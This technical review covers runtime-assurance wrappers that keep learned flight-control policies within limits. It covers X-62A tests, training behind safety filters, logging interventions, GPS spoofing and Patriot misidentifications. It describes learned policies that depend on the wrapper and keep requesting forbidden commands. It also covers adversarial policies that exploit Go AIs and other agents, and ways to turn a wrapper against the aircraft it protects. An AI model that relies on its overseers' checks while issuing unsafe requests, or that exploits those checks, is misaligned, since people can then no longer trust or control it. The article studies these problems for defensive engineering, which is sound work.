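Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base. They made five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024, covering 14 test points, and published the results in March 2026. They believe this was the first use of a controller based on control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. A human pilot sent the commands and tried to break the limits.

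The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from a geofence without changing its altitude. The turn's radius is V²/(g tan φ), where φ is the bank angle, so an aircraft flying straight at a geofence at 250 metres per second and banking at 60 degrees has to start turning about 3.7 kilometres away. For g-force, the wrapper simply capped the commanded value.

| Limits in force | What the pilot did | Result |
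|---|---|---|
| Between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Command stayed within 4 g; measured g went slightly over |
| Altitude from 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Pushed against the ceiling, then the floor | Both held; mild oscillation near the limits |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | Held; aircraft flew parallel to the fence |
| Geofence and altitude floor | Approached both at once in a shallow descent | Both held |
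| Geofence, altitude and g | Attacked repeatedly, in one test for ten minutes | Geofence and altitude held; slight g overshoots |

In one test with all three limits, the wrapper banked the aircraft to 75 degrees and held it parallel to the fence while the pilot tried to roll towards the fence. The pilot then turned away, regained control, and flew at the fence again with the nose down. As the aircraft neared the floor, the pilot pulled hard to climb. The wrapper allowed the climb but capped the command at 4 g.

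Singletary and colleagues report a success rate of 100 per cent and write that Guardrails ensured the prescribed limits in every test. But their measurements show g-force exceeding its limit by fractions of a g, so the g limit failed as a hard limit. This happened because the wrapper's model treats the response to a g command as a simple lag that never overshoots, while the real aircraft's controls are more complicated. A slightly lower cap or a better model of the controls would probably have prevented the overshoots.

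The oscillation came from the blending. When the pilot kept pushing the aircraft down near the floor, λ rose and fell, and control passed rapidly back and forth between pilot and backup, so the aircraft bounced gently up and down. Giving the backup more control near the edge would reduce this, but Singletary and colleagues wanted the pilot to keep some authority there. That reason largely disappears with a learned policy, although a policy trying to aim a gun might fly badly if the wrapper took over more abruptly. The wrapper also began to intervene well above the floor.

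The mathematical guarantee applies to the model, which treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind, changes in speed, and any angle between the aircraft's nose and its direction of travel. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. They argue from work on other robots that guarantees for simple models carry over to the full machine in practice. The altitude and geofence results support that view, but the g overshoots show that the guarantee carries over only approximately for the g limits.

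Fourteen successes are also a small sample. If each test point were an independent trial, a system with a true failure rate of 19 per cent would still succeed fourteen times in a row about one time in twenty. The pilot made several attacks in some tests, so the evidence is somewhat stronger than this calculation suggests. The altitude floor was more than three miles above sea level, so an aircraft that broke through it would still have had plenty of room below.

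A person flew the X-62A in all the reported tests, so none of them tested a learned policy. The aircraft can fly under AI control, and the article's introduction presents Guardrails as a supervisor for both AI and human pilots. The proof covers any source of commands that varies smoothly enough, as ordinary neural networks generally do. But a learned policy might expose differences between the model and the aircraft that a human pilot would not. For example, a policy giving fifty commands a second might excite the fast control responses that the model leaves out. Other wrappers have supervised neural networks, though in gentler tasks. Singletary and colleagues list taxiing under a neural network among the earlier successes of runtime assurance.

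### How much caution costs

A wrapper that always used the backup would never break a limit, but it would also prevent the policy from completing its task. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) studied this trade-off with a simulated six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of airspace in random winds. Without a wrapper, the drone left the box on about a quarter of its flights. The backup stopped the rotors and opened a parachute, which ended the mission.

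The baseline wrapper opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a fixed distance of the edge. A larger distance prevented more escapes but ended more missions unnecessarily. The alternative, a switch trained by reinforcement learning, used velocity and wind as well as distance. At the same rate of parachute use, it kept the drone inside the box more often than the baseline did.

However, the learned switch reintroduces the problem with penalties. Its reward was −1 for leaving the box and −α for opening the parachute. If the parachute always worked and later penalties were not discounted, the best switch would open it only when the risk of leaving the box exceeded α. With α = 0.1, it would leave the parachute closed at any risk up to 10 per cent.

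Miller and colleagues also trained a switch, but made the penalty too large for any reward to outweigh. The switch earned 1 for each step on which the untrusted controller was in charge, and a violation cost

1 / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

where γ is here the discount factor and n the greatest number of steps in an episode. With γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, that is about 1,500, while all the rewards together can never exceed 200. Even a violation on the last step, after discounting, cancels everything the switch could have earned.

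The theorem behind this covers only the best possible switch in a simulation without randomness. With randomness, the penalty must also be divided by the probability of the least likely sequence of n steps, which can make it extremely large. Training also only approximates the best switch. Miller and colleagues tested the candidates during training and kept the best performer among those that caused no violation, so their evidence of safety comes from test runs.

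They compared the result with a conventional wrapper that calculates every state the system might reach and switches if any is unsafe. The table shows the share of time each wrapper left the untrusted controller in control, averaged over 100 runs with random starting conditions. Neither wrapper allowed a violation in these runs.

| Simulated task | Conventional wrapper | Learned switch |
|---|---|---|
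| Car following another car | 20% | 65% |
| Vehicle following a leader on a circular path | 7% | 57% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 78% | 53% |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 48% | 89% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 54% | 47% |

In the aircraft task, the learned switch nearly doubled the use of the untrusted controller without reducing the safety margin. In a separate set of runs, the aircraft's closest approach was about 0.65 seconds from collision under the learned switch and 0.5 seconds under the conventional wrapper. Some of a conventional wrapper's caution is therefore unnecessary. When an obstacle was in the way, however, the learned switch kept a much larger margin and used the untrusted controller less.

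A hundred runs without a violation are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3 per cent. In the separate car runs, the conventional wrapper allowed one violation, and a version that used simulated paths and needed less computation allowed two. The untrusted controllers were hand-written formulas, and the only neural network was in the switch. A policy trained to win dogfights might spend much more time near the limits, so any wrapper might have to intervene more often.

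The conventional wrapper was also slow. On a laptop, it took about 180 milliseconds per decision in the aircraft task, long enough for the aircraft in the original dive to fall 23 metres. The learned switch took less than 4 milliseconds, but it used a neural network, which is hard to verify. For that reason, Lazarus and colleagues had restricted their own switch to a weighted sum of a few measurements.

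## What training behind a wrapper does to a policy

A designer can add a wrapper after training or have it in place while the policy learns. Adding it afterwards is simpler, but the policy then has to work with corrections that were absent during training. Training behind the wrapper prevents crashes during learning and lets the policy adapt to the corrections, but the policy may become dependent on the wrapper.

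### The requested command and the corrected one

The altitude wrapper in the earlier example lets an aircraft 500 feet above the deck sink at no more than 100 feet per second. Whether the policy requests 120, 150 or 300, the aircraft sinks at 100 and the reward is the same, so nothing in training favours a request of 100 over one of 300. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

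The training data can record either the requested command, 300, or the executed command, 100. If it records the 300, the algorithm learns that requesting 300 is harmless, which is true only while the wrapper is on. If it records the 100, the algorithm learns from a command that the policy did not choose. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends using the executed command to train the critic, the network that estimates future reward, because otherwise the critic attributes reward to commands that never took effect. But some algorithms, including PPO, learn only from the current policy's own choices. For these, the data must record the requested command, according to *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024).

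A designer can also penalise corrections:

reward used in training = task reward − α · (requested command − executed command)²

A request of 300 then incurs a penalty of 40,000α and one of 120 a penalty of 400α, so training pulls the request back towards 100. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, the reward for a shot could outweigh the altitude penalty. Behind a wrapper, the policy gains nothing from requesting a forbidden command, so in principle even a tiny penalty makes the permitted request better. In practice, the size of α matters a great deal. Some designers deliberately omit the penalty. *FAITH* (2026) trains its policy through the wrapper with no safety term in the task reward, and keeps the wrapper in deployment.

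### The 880-agent study

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to find out whether policies become dependent on runtime assurance. They used two learning algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which can also learn from older data. They used four wrappers. Two switch to a backup controller and two make the smallest correction, and each type came in one version with a safe set worked out in advance and another that predicts the recovery. There were five ways of training:

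1. No wrapper and no safety penalty.
2. No wrapper, with a penalty for breaking a limit.
3. A wrapper, with the requested command in the data.
4. The same, with a penalty whenever the wrapper intervenes.
5. A wrapper, with the corrected command in the data.

The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the craft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. A speed limit, about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres, tightens as the craft approaches. Each set-up produced ten agents from different random seeds, and each agent then ran 100 tests with the wrapper and 100 without it.

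The table gives averages for PPO agents trained behind a wrapper in the two-dimensional docking task, with the requested command in the data. The last two columns divide the average number of corrected or speeding steps by the average test length.

| Wrapper | Penalty for interventions | Docked, wrapper on | Docked, wrapper off | Steps corrected, wrapper on | Steps over the limit, wrapper off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
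| Switch, precomputed set | No | 85% | 83% | 69% | 67% |
| Switch, precomputed set | Yes | 88% | 89% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Switch, predicted recovery | No | 92% | 34% | 28% | 84% |
| Switch, predicted recovery | Yes | 73% | 46% | 18% | 36% |
| Smallest correction, precomputed set | No | 96% | 23% | 88% | 92% |
| Smallest correction, precomputed set | Yes | 93% | 80% | 39% | 39% |
| Smallest correction, predicted recovery | No | 96% | 19% | 88% | 93% |
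| Smallest correction, predicted recovery | Yes | 95% | 77% | 41% | 43% |

When agents trained with a wrapper but no penalty for speeding, removing the wrapper cut the docking rate by 58 to 77 percentage points in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the docking rate hardly changed, but the agents broke the speed limit on two-thirds of steps, so the docking rate alone would not have shown their dependence on the wrapper. Adding the penalty removed the dependence with one wrapper and reduced it with the others. Agents trained with the penalty but no wrapper docked about equally often with and without a wrapper, and exceeded the limit on at most 0.2 per cent of steps when flying without a wrapper.

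Putting the corrected command in the training data kept PPO from learning to dock reliably. Those agents docked in at most 3 per cent of tests, with or without the wrapper. This is consistent with the warning from Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, because PPO adjusts the probabilities of commands the policy produced, and the corrected command came from the wrapper.

On the pendulum, PPO agents that had trained on their own requested actions did equally well without the wrapper. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the wrapper, that which ones do depends partly on the random seed, and that training with runtime assurance always carries this risk. They found dependence less common with SAC, but the comparison is weak because no group of SAC agents docked in more than about 11 per cent of tests, so their success rate had little room to fall. One SAC group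 needed corrections on 4 per cent of steps, then broke the limit on 65 per cent of steps once the wrapper was off.

The study also ranks the wrappers and finds the precomputed switch the best one to train with, but chance may have played a large part in that ranking. The second way of training involves no wrapper, so the four groups that used it in two dimensions should have performed alike, yet they docked in 68, 69, 76 and 93 per cent of tests. Differences of 20 points between wrappers could therefore easily be luck. The comparison of results with the wrapper on and off is much more reliable because it uses the same agents.

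The scores also suggest that some wrappers failed to enforce the speed limit. Under the published reward, an agent that never breaks the limit can hardly score below about −3. Yet in seven of the eight docking set-ups, PPO agents trained without a penalty averaged below −10 with the wrapper on, so the wrapper probably let them break the limit repeatedly. With the penalty, seven of the eight groups scored about 2. This may be because a wrapper can block occasional forbidden requests but not constant ones.

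Hamilton and colleagues designed their study to avoid the unfair comparisons behind most of the gains they had tried to reproduce. Besides uneven tuning, they found studies that gave only the safe agents easier starting positions. Others made the ordinary agents continue after a crash, so these agents also had to learn to recover from situations no real vehicle could recover from. Many studies reported results from a single random seed.

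### How large the penalty has to be

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the penalty on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. They set the position limits 5 per cent inside the path, so following the path exactly would break them. The wrapper predicted the quadrotor's motion and made small corrections. The maximum score was 250.

| Training | Score, wrapper on | Score, wrapper off |
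|---|---|---|
| No wrapper, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No wrapper, best penalty for violations | 210 | 222 |
| Behind the wrapper, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Behind the wrapper, α = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Behind the wrapper, α = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Behind the wrapper, α = 100 | 202 | 202 |

With the penalty α set to 1, the policy scored best with the wrapper but was almost useless without it. Raising α to 10 restored the average score without the wrapper and lowered the score with it by only three points, far less than the normal variation between runs. On this evidence, a developer gives up very little by choosing the larger penalty. Larger penalties also led to fewer violations without the wrapper, but every policy still broke some limits.

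Training behind the wrapper also cut violations during training from at least 67 per cent of steps to about 0.2 per cent, and made the policy fly more smoothly. A policy trained without the wrapper tends to push against a limit, get pushed back and push again, which makes the motion jerky. But an ordinary penalty for violations achieved much of this too. On a real drone, policies trained behind the wrapper scored up to 316 out of 375, compared with 312 with the ordinary penalty and 264 with neither.

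### The proof that a wrapper need not cost performance

Engineers have often assumed that a wrapper holds a policy back. In October 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that it need not. They define a perfect filter φ as one that turns every request into a safe command and leaves every safe request unchanged. A command is safe if some way of staying inside the limits for ever remains afterwards. Let V(s) be the most reward obtainable from state s. Behind the filter,

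V(s) = max over all requests a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the next state. The commands that come out of φ are exactly the safe commands, so the maximum over all requests equals the maximum over safe commands only:

V(s) = max over safe commands a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

This second equation describes the best policy that never breaks a limit. A policy that is optimal behind the filter therefore gets as much reward as the best policy trained to respect the limits, provided it flies with the same filter.

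The result concerns the policy and filter together, so it doesn't contradict the 880-agent study. In the altitude example, requests of 100 and 300 produce the same flight, so both can belong to an optimal policy. The proof also holds for a policy that would dive into the ground without the filter.

It also assumes that a perfect filter exists and stays the same over time, that every training episode starts in a state from which safety is possible, that the rewards are bounded, and that the environment does not change its behaviour. The learning algorithm must also converge, which does not always happen with large neural networks.

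Most of these are hard to satisfy in air combat. Oh and colleagues say that calculating the filter exactly does not scale beyond six continuous state variables. Six might be enough for the hard deck alone, since height, speed, dive angle and bank angle cover most of the problem. Keeping two fighters apart takes at least 18, for the position, velocity and attitude of both. Real wrappers are also stricter than a perfect one. Guardrails, the wrapper flown on the X-62A, dilutes even harmless commands near the edge of the safe region, so a policy behind it may be unable to fly some of the best safe manoeuvres.

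Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on a simulated car. One that simulated the recovery allowed no violations, while one that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some. With either filter, the policy earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. But a car can stop, which gives the filter an easy safe condition to aim for, whereas a fighter has to keep flying and an opponent may follow it through the recovery.

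The opponent creates the hardest problem, because an enemy who changes tactics changes the environment. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Turning Safety into Competence* that the proof does not apply directly to contests. They prove a two-player version, in which neither player can gain by switching to another safe policy. This version requires perfect filters for both sides and an opponent who also uses only safe commands, so it does not cover an enemy pilot willing to risk a collision.

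Wu and colleagues' experiments still support training behind the wrapper. Two simulated four-legged robots raced to cross each other's line, and a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Policies trained behind a learned filter won 76.5 per cent of their games, against 56 per cent for the next best method, but still broke a rule in 10 per cent. Adding the filter only after training made other policies safer but hardly changed how often they won. In a version with an attacker and a defender, adding it afterwards cut the strongest rival method's win rate from 68 to 46 per cent. The researchers explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting them.

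### Training a policy to manage without the wrapper

A policy can be trained not to depend on the wrapper, at least in easier tasks. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combined a wrapper in training with a reward for requesting safe commands. A humanoid robot trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles with no wrapper running.

The method did worse in crowded spaces when Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, tested it on simulated robots crossing a room. With one robot, at most 4 per cent of episodes had a collision. With three robots that controlled their acceleration, the figure was 23 to 67 per cent. (This was a rival's test of the method, although both sides used the same wrapper.)

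Gadipudi and colleagues identify two causes of a policy's dependence on the wrapper. Action aliasing makes the algorithm overvalue unsafe requests, and the wrapper keeps near-collisions out of the training data, so the policy never learns what to do in one. They tested the causes separately, with three robots and four obstacles. When the wrapper was removed, a SAC policy trained behind it collided in 98 per cent of episodes, and a policy that learned only from executed commands collided in 8 per cent. With 16 robots, both policies collided in every episode, because neither had been trained in such crowding.

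One remedy is to generate near-collision states, record the wrapper's action in each, and train the policy to copy those actions, which requires no dangerous driving. Policies trained this way that observed only their immediate surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without a wrapper. If the episodes were comparable independent trials, that would put the true collision rate below about 0.2 per cent. Policies that observed the whole room still collided in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes in the most crowded setting. In tests with small real drones, 17 of 18 flights ended without contact.

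Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound on the collision probability for robots that control their speed directly, but the bound holds only if the invented states cover the situations the policy will meet. These robots were designed to avoid one another, whereas an opponent in a dogfight looks for situations that the designer did not include.

### Why interventions belong in the log

A policy can have a perfect record while often requesting forbidden commands. For example, the scores of the docking agents trained behind the switch with predicted recovery, without a penalty, showed no speeding, although the wrapper was correcting the agents on more than a quarter of steps.

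A simple formula shows why, as with Auto GCAS, frequent interventions make even a small failure rate matter:

violations per fight ≈ occasions per fight when the wrapper must act × probability that it fails on an occasion

Suppose a wrapper fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A policy that needs it once in a hundred fights will break the limit about once in a million fights, while one that needs it five times per fight will break the limit about once in 2,000. A test of 200 fights would probably record no violations by either policy, but it would record about two interventions for the first and a thousand for the second. The difference between the policies therefore shows up in the intervention rate long before it shows up in violations.

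How often a wrapper corrects a policy depends on the wrapper as well as the policy. In Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, one smallest-correction wrapper corrected agents trained without a wrapper on 17 per cent of steps, but those agents exceeded the limit on only 0.2 per cent of steps when they flew without it, so most of the corrections prevented no violation. In three dimensions, another wrapper intervened at every step and cut the docking rate of agents trained without a wrapper from 80 to 3 per cent, so the fault presumably lay in the wrapper.

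An intervention rate of zero doesn't prove that a policy is safe. One group of agents in three dimensions triggered no interventions, but exceeded the limit on about one step per test with the wrapper off. Since the wrapper never acted, the flights should have been much the same with or without it. Either the wrapper missed those violations or the two counts measure slightly different things.

A useful log therefore records the requested command, the executed command and the aircraft's state at each intervention. The size of the correction helps distinguish a request slightly over the limit from a dive at the ground. Engineers can also replay these situations in simulation with the wrapper off and count how many end in a violation. For a release gate, the log should include every refused request to fire. If the gate was in place during training and refusals carried no penalty, requesting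 a forbidden shot had the same result as holding fire, so training did not discourage forbidden requests.

### When the wrapper fails

If a fault switches off the wrapper, a dependent policy keeps issuing the same requests, but now they take effect. In the 30-degree dive described earlier, recovery has to start at 2,340 feet to stay above a 1,000-foot deck. A policy that relies on the wrapper to pull up may bring the aircraft to that point several times in a fight. If the wrapper fails at that point and a safety pilot starts the same recovery two seconds late, the aircraft will bottom out about 180 feet above the ground, and with a three-second delay it will crash.

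A gate can fail in the same way. If a software fault leaves the authorisation term permanently true, a policy that requests a shot at every step will fire as soon as the other conditions hold, though a policy that had learned to wait for permission might not.

If the wrapper fails, the safest response is therefore to lock the weapon and transfer control from the policy to an independent backup controller. The backup and the lock must work without the wrapper, so they can't share its sensors, computer or power supply.

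## Limits that depend on sensing, on meaning or on an opponent

A wrapper works with estimates, so even a perfect one can only keep the estimated value inside the limit, not the true value. An altimeter's error is usually small enough to ignore. Position is harder to establish when an enemy interferes with navigation, and a target's identity is even harder to establish.

### A geofence with a navigation error

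Let d be the aircraft's true distance inside the fence and d̂ the distance that the wrapper calculates. If the navigation error never exceeds E, then

d ≥ d̂ − E

so a wrapper that keeps d̂ at E or more also keeps the aircraft inside. This margin comes on top of the room for the turn, which was about 3.7 kilometres in the earlier geofence example. A satellite navigation error of 10 metres hardly changes that.

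If the satellite signal disappears, the aircraft has to rely on inertial navigation, which adds up measured accelerations and so accumulates their errors. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) gives the drift as 0.8 nautical miles per hour "or worse". After an hour at that rate, the error is about 1.5 kilometres, so the aircraft has to start its turn 5.2 kilometres from the fence.

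The same drift shrinks the area in which a release gate can allow a shot. Suppose the orders permit impacts inside a 10-kilometre square, and the aircraft locates its targets relative to itself. The gate must then exclude a strip of width E along every side.

| Time without satellite navigation | E at 0.8 nautical miles per hour | Share of the square left | Share left with a one-in-a-thousand margin |
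|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.7 km | 73% | 37% |
| 1 hour | 1.5 km | 50% | 5% |
| 2 hours | 3.0 km | 17% | None |
| 3 hours | 4.4 km | 1% | None |

The third column assumes that drift never exceeds 0.8 nautical miles per hour. But engineers usually quote drift as a median, so half of all flights do worse. If the error in each direction follows a normal distribution, a margin equal to the median fails at any one side about 12 per cent of the time. The last column uses a margin that fails there one time in a thousand, which leaves almost nothing after an hour.

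### False satellite signals

Jamming blocks satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with imitations that make the receiver report a false position. An enemy who spoofs the signal chooses the size of the error, so no fixed margin is large enough. If the margin is 2 kilometres, the enemy can shift the reported position by 3. A check for sudden jumps offers little protection, because a shift that grows by 5 metres per second looks smooth and reaches 3 kilometres in ten minutes.

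The wrapper can compare the satellite position with the inertial one and raise an alarm if they differ by more than the inertial system could have drifted. This allowance grows by 0.41 metres per second if the drift rate is 0.8 nautical miles per hour. But the inertial position may be wrong by the full allowance in the opposite direction, so a careful enemy can shift the satellite position by twice the allowance without raising an alarm, or about 3 kilometres after an hour. A wrapper that ignored the satellites would need only half that margin. The comparison also fails if the navigation system has used the false fixes to correct its inertial drift.

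Keeping a minimum separation from an opponent also depends on knowing where the opponent is. Search, a US Air Force test pilot, points out that the other aircraft sent its data to the agents on the X-62A, so they didn't have to sense it. An enemy won't send its position, or may send a false one. Onboard radar can give ambiguous ranges and speeds, and infrared cameras can lose a target against the sky.

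### What 95 per cent confidence means

A release gate might let the policy fire only if a classifier labels the target hostile with a confidence above 0.95. A target that the classifier confidently mislabels as hostile also passes this gate. If hostile objects are rare, mislabeled targets may outnumber the hostile ones that pass.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq provides realistic numbers. In 30 days, Patriot, a US surface-to-air missile system, engaged 9 ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense. Imagine a classifier that labels 99 per cent of missiles as hostile, and 0.1 per cent of friendly sorties. If it learned from equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, its confidence in a hostile label is

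0.99 / (0.99 + 0.001) ≈ 99.9 per cent

which is correct for the training data and easily passes the gate. In Iraq, however, it would label about 9 missiles and 41 friendly sorties as hostile. Only 18 per cent of its hostile labels would be right. To reach 95 per cent, it could mislabel no more than about one friendly sortie in 87,000.

A designer who knows the base rate can correct for it by multiplying the reported odds by 9/41,000. A reported confidence of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, then corresponds to a true probability of 0.4 per cent. The gate's threshold would have to rise to about 0.99999, and few classifiers can support that level of precision. The base rate also changes during a war, and a threshold that suits a quiet night would block too many shots during a mass missile attack.

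Patriot did much better than this imaginary classifier. It shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, an error rate of 0.005 per cent. But two of the eleven objects it engaged were friendly, so 82 per cent of its engagements were correct.

A learned policy could raise the risk of misidentification by looking at the same aircraft repeatedly. If every look at a friendly aircraft had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of producing a hostile label, a hundred looks would produce at least one hostile label about 10 per cent of the time. Successive looks at the same object are usually similar, which lowers this figure. But a policy rewarded for firing may learn which viewing angles produce high-confidence hostile labels, and fly to them.

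### Civilians and the meaning of a rule

A rule such as "no civilians within 100 metres" requires the gate to confirm that no civilians are there. Suppose civilians are within 100 metres of 20 per cent of targets, and a camera detects them 90 per cent of the time when they are outdoors. If the camera detects nobody, the chance that civilians are present falls to 0.02/0.82, or 2.4 per cent. If any civilians would be indoors, where the camera cannot detect them, the chance stays at 20 per cent, whatever confidence the software reports that the picture is empty.

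Better cameras would not settle who counts as a civilian, because a person's status depends on what he is doing and why. Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender. A man with a rifle could be a fighter, a police officer or a farmer guarding his animals, and his status can change while he stands in the same place. An engineer can substitute something measurable, such as the presence of a rifle, but the gate then enforces that substitute instead of the legal distinction.

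### The Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer identified missiles by fixed rules about flight profile and other characteristics. One was whether the object answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio question that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The rules for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they covered many types from around the world. The Tornado matched them when it began its descent.

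The aircraft also failed to answer the IFF signal, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display. Procedures existed for aircraft without IFF, but the aircrew had no reason to use them. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, which the battery had not loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement. The Ministry of Defence summary concludes that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

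*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British defence minister Caplin (2004), however, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and the British inquiry also listed the classification rules, the rules of engagement, and the crew's training. The British account is more useful for designing a gate, because transponder failures were predictable. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. A rule that treats silence as a sign of hostility needs to allow for such failures.

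On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Newdick (2026) recounts in *Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* that the first battery passed its report to the centre, which also designated the jet a missile. Seconds later, the second battery made the same error and concluded that it was the missile's target, and the matching reports made everyone more confident.

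The three checks were not independent, since two used the same kind of system and the centre was working from their reports, so the extra checks added little protection. Three independent checks that each err once in a thousand times would all be wrong only once in a billion. Adding a second classifier to a gate helps equally little if it learned from the same data as the first.

People approved both shots, but the Defense Science Board describes the operating protocol as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. The Board recommended giving operators more control. Under the same protocol, the system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Eight of those engagements clearly succeeded and one probably did. Stricter rules and a longer wait might have saved the two aircraft, at some risk of letting a missile through.

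### Opponents that search for weaknesses

Opponents sometimes forced the AlphaDogfight agents through the hard deck without having trained specifically to do so. An adversarial policy is trained to defeat one particular learned agent, often by leading it into situations that the agent rarely encountered in training.

The best evidence comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captured the ring because KataGo did not detect the threat. The adversary won 97 per cent of games against one version of KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

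Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added positions from the attack to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network.

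| Defence | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Computing used, relative to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions in training | Variant of the ring | 92% | 8% |
| Known attack positions in training | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 90% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Elongated ring | 81% | Under 5% |

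The program with the different network also lost to ring attacks. After nine rounds, the defender beat nearly all the attacks it had trained against, and new attacks on it required more computation when it searched further ahead. But its training did not generalise to slightly different rings, which human players find no harder to handle.

The gift attack wins by exploiting a hard limit, Go's rule against moves that repeat an earlier position. The adversary gets its victim to give away two stones in a place where the rule, which the game enforces perfectly, then prevents the victim from recapturing. The victim had trained under the rule and even received an input marking the forbidden moves.

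An attacker needs a way to practise, though, and Tseng and colleagues assume that it can run the victim's network on any input. An enemy might get such access by stealing the software or capturing an aircraft. Without it, the enemy would have to practise on an imitation. Losing at Go is also different from breaking a safety limit, and the Go programs had no wrapper protecting them.

An adversary may not need to take part in a contest to affect it. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystander agents that shared an environment with the victim policies but did not join their task. The bystanders earned reward when the victims suffered damage or delay, which a second network estimated from what the bystanders could observe. They cut the victims' win rate by 87 to 96 per cent on four maps of the video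 game StarCraft II, and by 80 and 40 per cent in two driving simulations. In a few further experiments, existing defences failed to stop the attacks. The victims could not adapt because their policies were frozen, but a deployed policy would usually be frozen too.

One defence is to train against interference from the start. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) trains a set of policies that keep drones apart. During training, the command that the drone carries out is a mixture:

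a = (1 − α) · a_agent + α · a_adversary

With α = 0.2, the adversary contributes a fifth of every command. Changing α prepares the policy for a different strength of attack. The Go results are a reason for some caution, since the defenders there also did well against the attacks they had trained on. Air combat research is less advanced, and in their November 2026 summary Dantas and colleagues still list training against adaptive opponents as future work.

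### Turning the wrapper against the aircraft

A wrapper's response is predictable by design, so an opponent who knows the rule can trigger it. Suppose the opponent dives towards the hard deck and the policy follows at 30 degrees, as in the earlier example. The wrapper takes over at 2,340 feet and pulls 4 g. For about the next five seconds, the opponent can calculate where the aircraft will be, which makes it an easier target. An opponent able to pull 5 g can also stay in the dive longer and level out below the aircraft.

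An opponent can escape by crossing a geofence that the policy cannot cross. It could also drive the aircraft towards the fence and wait for the wrapper to turn the aircraft back. These examples are inferred from the geometry rather than from experiments, but both tactics require far less skill than the Go attacks. Human pilots under similar rules face the same tactics.

A designer could have the wrapper choose at random among several safe recoveries. At the edge of the safe set only one recovery may remain, so the wrapper would have to act earlier, while there are still several, and would interrupt the policy more often.

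### When no command is safe

A wrapper can guarantee a limit only while some command still satisfies it. If two aircraft approach head-on at 250 metres per second each, they close at 500 metres per second. An aircraft making a level 4 g turn needs about a second to roll into the turn and another 2.8 seconds to move 500 feet to one side. The wrapper therefore has to act when the aircraft are about 1.9 kilometres apart, provided the other one flies straight. If the other pilot turns just as hard toward the same side, the turn gains no separation. Against an equally capable opponent that is willing to collide, the only reliable way to keep the 500 feet is to avoid the head-on pass.

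Several limits together make such situations more common. Molnar and colleagues combine collision avoidance and several geofence boundaries into a single barrier function, so the wrapper has one rule to satisfy. A usual way to combine margins h₁ and h₂ is a smooth version of the smaller one:

h = −(1/κ) · ln(e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂))

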